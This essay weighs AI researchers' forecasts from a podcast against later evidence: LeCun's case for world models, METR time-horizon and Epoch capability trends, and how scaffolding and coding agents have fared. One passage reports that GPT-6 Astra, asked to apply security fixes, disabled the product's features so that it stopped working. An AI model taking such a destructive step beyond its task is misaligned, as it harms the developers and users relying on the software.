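Yann LeCun, who called language models a dead end in his May 2026 interview, accepts that they are useful products. In Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he argues that they cannot predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model a messy physical world. Planning means imagining several actions, predicting what each would lead to and choosing among them, so a system that predicts badly will plan badly. Text is a poor source for such predictions, since a sentence about a falling glass leaves out most of what determines where the pieces land.

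LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A video generator has to produce every pixel of the next frame, including the movement of each leaf on a tree, which nobody could predict. JEPA turns the scene into a compact description and predicts only how that description will change. The description can leave out the leaves and keep the car coming down the road. He considers this essential for robots and industrial systems.

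One reply to LeCun is that language models now act as agents, which can run a program, read the error and try again. They don't need to predict the result of an action if they can easily observe it. LeCun's case is therefore strongest where mistakes are slow, expensive or impossible to undo. Google partly agrees with him. Vinyals described world models, which predict how a scene will change, as a route to AGI, but Google is developing them alongside its language models. LeCun predicted that the industry would recognise the need for a new approach by early 2027.

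### What later measurements show

The length of task that models can complete is the clearest check on the plateau claims. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of between three and four times a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which is growth of about ten times a year. The doubling time therefore got shorter, when a plateau in late 2025 should have made it longer.

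In February 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* made a more careful prediction of a slowdown. It forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of labs' computing budgets. A lab can quickly multiply the compute it uses for RL while that is a small part of its total, but not once it is a large part. By November there was no sign of a slowdown, but the forecast also covers 2027, so it could still prove right.

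Other measurements are consistent with METR's. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, starting around when reasoning models appeared in 2024.

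METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check the finding about diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

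The evidence so far therefore goes against claims of a general plateau. Brown and McGrew expected RL and test-time compute to take over as sources of progress, and this has held up well, since the acceleration began with the models that use them. Sutskever's claim about pre-training is harder to judge. Scores reflect the combined effects of larger pre-training runs, more RL and longer thinking, so gains from pre-training could have flattened while scores kept rising.

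The same measurements are much less useful for assessing Tworek's objection, because METR's tasks are mostly checkable software work, where RL works best. In *Against the METR graph*, Transformer criticises people who treat the trend as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Models did worse on METR's newer, more open-ended tests. METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

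Tworek would have predicted this pattern, but so would someone who thinks ability spreads from trained tasks to untrained ones after a delay. To tell the two views apart, an evaluator would have to repeat the same tests of judgement on new models and know which skills the labs had trained in between, which labs rarely publish. If scores rose on skills that nobody had trained, Tworek would be wrong about transfer. His point about learning from failure would need a separate test, in which a model fails at a task and later faces a related one in a new conversation.

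LeCun's objection has been tested even less. A model that can finish a 27-hour programming task is doing something very like planning, so it is hard to argue that language models can't plan at all. But neither METR's software tasks nor Epoch's index measures whether a model can foresee what will happen when a robot pulls a plate from the bottom of a stack. His prediction about the industry will also be hard to judge. If labs add world models to their language models, LeCun could say they have accepted his view, while the labs could say they are continuing their existing approach. A stricter criterion would be whether a leading lab moves most of its training compute to something like JEPA. In December 2026, the models at the top of Epoch's index were still language models.

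## The closing round: the pace of progress, and what is overhyped or underhyped

The show has had a quickfire round since it began. Clem Delangue's interview in February 2023 closed with four minutes of "Rapid fire", and each of the next five episodes had a version of it, according to the notes in My Podcast Data. The question about hype got its own heading, "over-hyped/under-hyped", on 31 May 2023, in an interview with Tantum Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and the White House. Redpoint used that heading in 25 of the 35 numbered episodes from then until early September 2024. The question was Redpoint's as much as Effron's, since Erica Brescia and Jordan Segall's interview with Andriy Mulyar also has the heading. From October 2024 the heading was usually just "Quickfire", so the notes no longer show which questions came up.

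Most guests spent little time on the question. According to the time codes, Arthur Mensch of Mistral spent 13 seconds on it and Harrison Chase of the developer-tools company LangChain spent 30, while Swyx and Fanelli spent more than 13 minutes in March 2025. The other closing questions in 2024 suited founders, and several guests talked about what had surprised them in building their company, which AI start-ups excited them, or what else they would like to build.

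In The Transcript Desk's edited version of Jakub Pachocki's closing round from April 2026, Effron asked what Pachocki had changed his mind about in the past year and when robotics would have its "ChatGPT moment". He did not ask what was overhyped or underhyped, but he came close to the latter by asking for "one thing you think we are 'under-thinking' right now as a society". Effron, who had recently become a father, last asked how to raise the next generation.

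### Forecasts of the pace

Noam Brown gave the plainest answer on pace in December 2024, when he said he expected models to improve faster in 2025 than they had in 2024, according to TubeGraph. Its time codes show that he gave his overhyped and underhyped picks and this forecast within 40 seconds, too little time to explain them. Earlier in the interview, though, he had said that pre-training still worked and that test-time compute was so new that researchers had plenty of easy improvements left to find. A lab with two sources of gains should move faster than it did with one. Brown also described broad agreement inside OpenAI that progress would accelerate. His colleagues knew about work that outsiders hadn't seen, though they also had good reason to think well of it.

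Brown's forecast was right, as far as anyone can measure. Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, which was in the last few months of 2024, so they were available for all of 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown recalls that labs still used a test of grade-school maths as a standard benchmark in 2024. Models then moved through a series of harder tests, up to the qualifying rounds for the American olympiad team, and in July 2025 OpenAI's model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results are not conclusive, because each test replaced an easier one with no common scale between them, and OpenAI had chosen to concentrate on mathematics. Brown also never specified how to measure progress, so someone who cared mainly about the quality of a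 model's prose, for example, could have judged his forecast differently.

In April 2026, Effron asked Pachocki a narrower version of the question, about what would change for software developers over the next three to six months. He joked that three and six months "are very different timelines in this world". Pachocki expected that developers would gradually be able to give vaguer instructions and supervise the model less. He thought models that could work on their own for a couple of days were not far off. He also said that his own timelines for highly capable models had become shorter.

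Those six months ended in October. At the end of that month, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described a team that lets coding agents build a game with very little supervision. The team said that Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 made this possible and that Opus 5.5 wasn't quite good enough. Willison thought the approach was working surprisingly well for a game but had trouble imagining it for software where mistakes matter more. When the team had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review, the model switched off the product's features to secure them, and everything stopped working.

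Pachocki therefore seems to have been right about the direction. His "couple of days" is harder to check, because METR's 27-hour figure measures how long a skilled person would need for a task, and the model may finish in a fraction of that time.

A year-on-year comparison also hides differences in how fast a model's various abilities improve. According to Latent Space, Swyx told Effron in April 2026 that memory was the slowest part of AI to improve. Context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had grown far more slowly than people had hoped, and windows of a million tokens (pieces of words) had not changed most real work. Someone who writes short programs and someone who needs a model to keep track of a two-year legal case could both be right even if they gave opposite answers about the same year's progress.

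### What guests called overhyped

Redpoint's notes usually mention that the hype question came up but omit the guest's answer. None of the 25 headings contains an answer. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, is an exception because Redpoint put his answer in the episode title. The table also includes answers to related questions about what guests had changed their minds on and what they thought people were neglecting.

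| Guest | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amjad Masad, Replit | February 2024 | Overhyped: chatbots |
| Noam Brown, OpenAI | December 2024 | Overhyped: prompting techniques and scaffolding. Underhyped: o1 |
| Peter Deng, Felicis | August 2025 | Overhyped: current agents |
| Nicole Brichtova and Oliver Wang, Google | September 2025 | Overhyped: the expectation of getting production-ready content from a prompt |
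| Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic | December 2025 | Underappreciated: alignment work as a way to get models that think independently |
| Jerry Tworek, formerly OpenAI | January 2026 | Neglected: preparing society for the automation of work |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | April 2026 | Changed his mind on: how much to focus on putting AI to use. Neglected: jobs, concentrated wealth and who controls automated organisations |
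| swyx, Latent Space | April 2026 | Changed his mind on: open models and fine-tuning, both of which he now rates more highly |

Most of these answers are summaries rather than quotations. Brown's come from TubeGraph's machine-generated text. Those of Deng, the Google researchers, Na Penn and Tworek come from Redpoint's descriptions of whole interviews, so some may have come up well before the closing round. The table also lists more things as overhyped than underhyped. This may not be representative of the guests' views, since "chatbots are overhyped" makes a better title than praise for something obscure.

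Pachocki's answer about society is the most developed. He began with jobs and the concentration of wealth, which he thought policymakers would need to address. He then described an automated company or research laboratory that could achieve a great deal under the control of very few people. Nobody has worked out how to govern such an organisation, and he did not think creating one would require robots. On children, he said that today's technical challenges might become "more of a pastime", but that people would still need a basic education to think problems through.

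"Overhyped" compares a thing with its reputation, so a guest can call agents overhyped and still be bullish about them. If investors were nearly certain that agents would take over most office work within three years, a guest who put the chance at 50% should call agents overhyped, even though that forecast is extremely bullish. Deng, who had led product work at OpenAI, dismissed current agents, but in the same interview he expected ChatGPT to connect with apps such as Uber, which would let an assistant do more on its user's behalf.

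Reputations also change, sometimes within weeks. Brown called o1 underhyped the day before its full release, when few people outside OpenAI had used the finished model. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon released reasoning models of their own, as Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* recounts, and by the spring his judgement, though good when he made it, would have been out of date.

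The Google researchers avoided part of this problem by naming the expectation they thought was wrong, that one prompt yields an image fit to publish. A designer can test that, but Masad's "chatbots" could mean the technology, the companies or the habit of adding a chat box to every product.

None of the verdicts on what is overhyped or underhyped includes a probability or a deadline. Ari Morcos and Rob Toews ended their December 2025 round-up with predictions for 2026, which listeners can check after the year ends. Morcos gave odds of more than 50% that a Chinese open-source model would be the world's best at least once in 2026, and Toews forecast that Sam Altman would no longer be OpenAI's chief executive by the end of the year.

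### Scaffolding after two years

Brown bases his case against scaffolding on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that over the history of AI, methods that improve with more computing power and data have beaten methods that rely on human cleverness. A developer in 2024 might have written code to split a job into steps, send each step to a model, check the reply and try again, because models often failed to stay on track during long tasks. Brown saw o1 as a proof of concept that a model could work out the intermediate steps itself. Once a model could do that reliably, the developer's code would be unnecessary or even a hindrance. He therefore warned start-ups not to invest heavily in working around the limits of current models, according to TubeGraph.

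The warning was sound. Legora's chief executive told Effron and Logan Bartlett in early 2026 that a company like his has to accept that a model update can wipe out nine months of work. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had forced Legora to rebuild core features from scratch. Swyx said Harrison Chase had needed to reinvent LangChain every year since he started it.

But scaffolding as a whole did not go away. According to Redpoint's summary, Na Penn said a year after Brown's interview that it had evolved from "training wheels" into something that amplifies a model's intelligence. Olivier Godement, who leads OpenAI's products for businesses, told Effron around the same time that automating a complete job still took a lot of scaffolding and testing. In April 2026, swyx ranked harness engineering just below OpenClaw, an AI agent, among the subjects engineers were thinking about.

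Most of these views are compatible if we separate scaffolding that becomes less useful as models improve from scaffolding that becomes more useful. Code that breaks a task into steps becomes less useful because a better model can plan for itself, while a connection to a law firm's document store becomes more useful because a better model can do more with the documents. Na Penn draws much the same distinction between training wheels and amplifiers. Brown's objection applies to the planning code. He expected even a very general model to call specialised tools where they were cheaper or faster, such as a calculator for multiplication.

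The part that survived has also become simpler. Swyx thought engineers had largely settled on "skills" (text files of instructions, each with a few scripts attached) and on agents that use tools in a loop with access to a file system. He could not see how the format could get simpler, but he advised against staking a reputation on it lasting.

Oriol Vinyals extended Brown's argument in May 2026. According to Unsupervised Learning, he expected models to write their own scaffolding eventually. Scaffolding would remain, but people would no longer write it. A month later Willison wrote about Ornith-1.0, an open-weight coding model that its developers call "self-scaffolding", so at least one team was already trying this. Vinyals also said that developers need to optimise the model and the system around it together, which is easiest for a company that owns both, like the one he works for.

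Pachocki was more specific. He told Effron that the harness "shouldn't be a limitation for very long", because labs would build general ones, and that Codex already worked quite well outside programming. That July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a product for general office work built on the Codex harness, according to moon.fm. Two years after Brown's forecast, developers have less reason to write their own harness but still need one. Brown said only "eventually", so the rest of his forecast could still come true.

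### Agents after fourteen months

Deng made his remark in August 2025, when the evidence largely supported it. METR had recently reported the trial in which AI assistants slowed programmers down, but many companies were selling agents as workers who needed no supervision.

Coding soon became an exception. In the next episode, Tri Dao, who writes some of the most heavily optimised code in AI, said tools such as Claude Code made him 1.5 times as productive at writing it. By the end of the year, Godement thought engineers would "riot" if their employers took such tools away. In the April 2026 joint episode, swyx called 2025 the year of coding agents and predicted that in 2026 they would be "breaking containment" to do everything else. Morcos and Toews returned in June and discussed how soon AI might build its own successors.

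It's unclear from Redpoint's summary whether Deng meant to include coding agents. If he did, he was wrong within months about how useful they would be, at least to skilled programmers. If he meant agents that book travel or run a company's accounts, he had a much better case, and Na Penn partly agreed with him that winter. She blamed product design, and if she was right, customers who bought agents in 2025 could have been disappointed for reasons unrelated to the model.

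In July, less than two weeks after ChatGPT Work launched, it and Codex had 10 million users between them, by OpenAI's count. This was an early test of Swyx's prediction, and it is strong evidence of demand beyond programmers. It is weaker evidence against Deng's view that the product's reputation was excessive, because people try a product because of its reputation. Success rates on real work are a better guide. In October 2026, the success rates of OpenAI's research agents still varied so much from task to task that the agents deserved the hype for some jobs and not for others.
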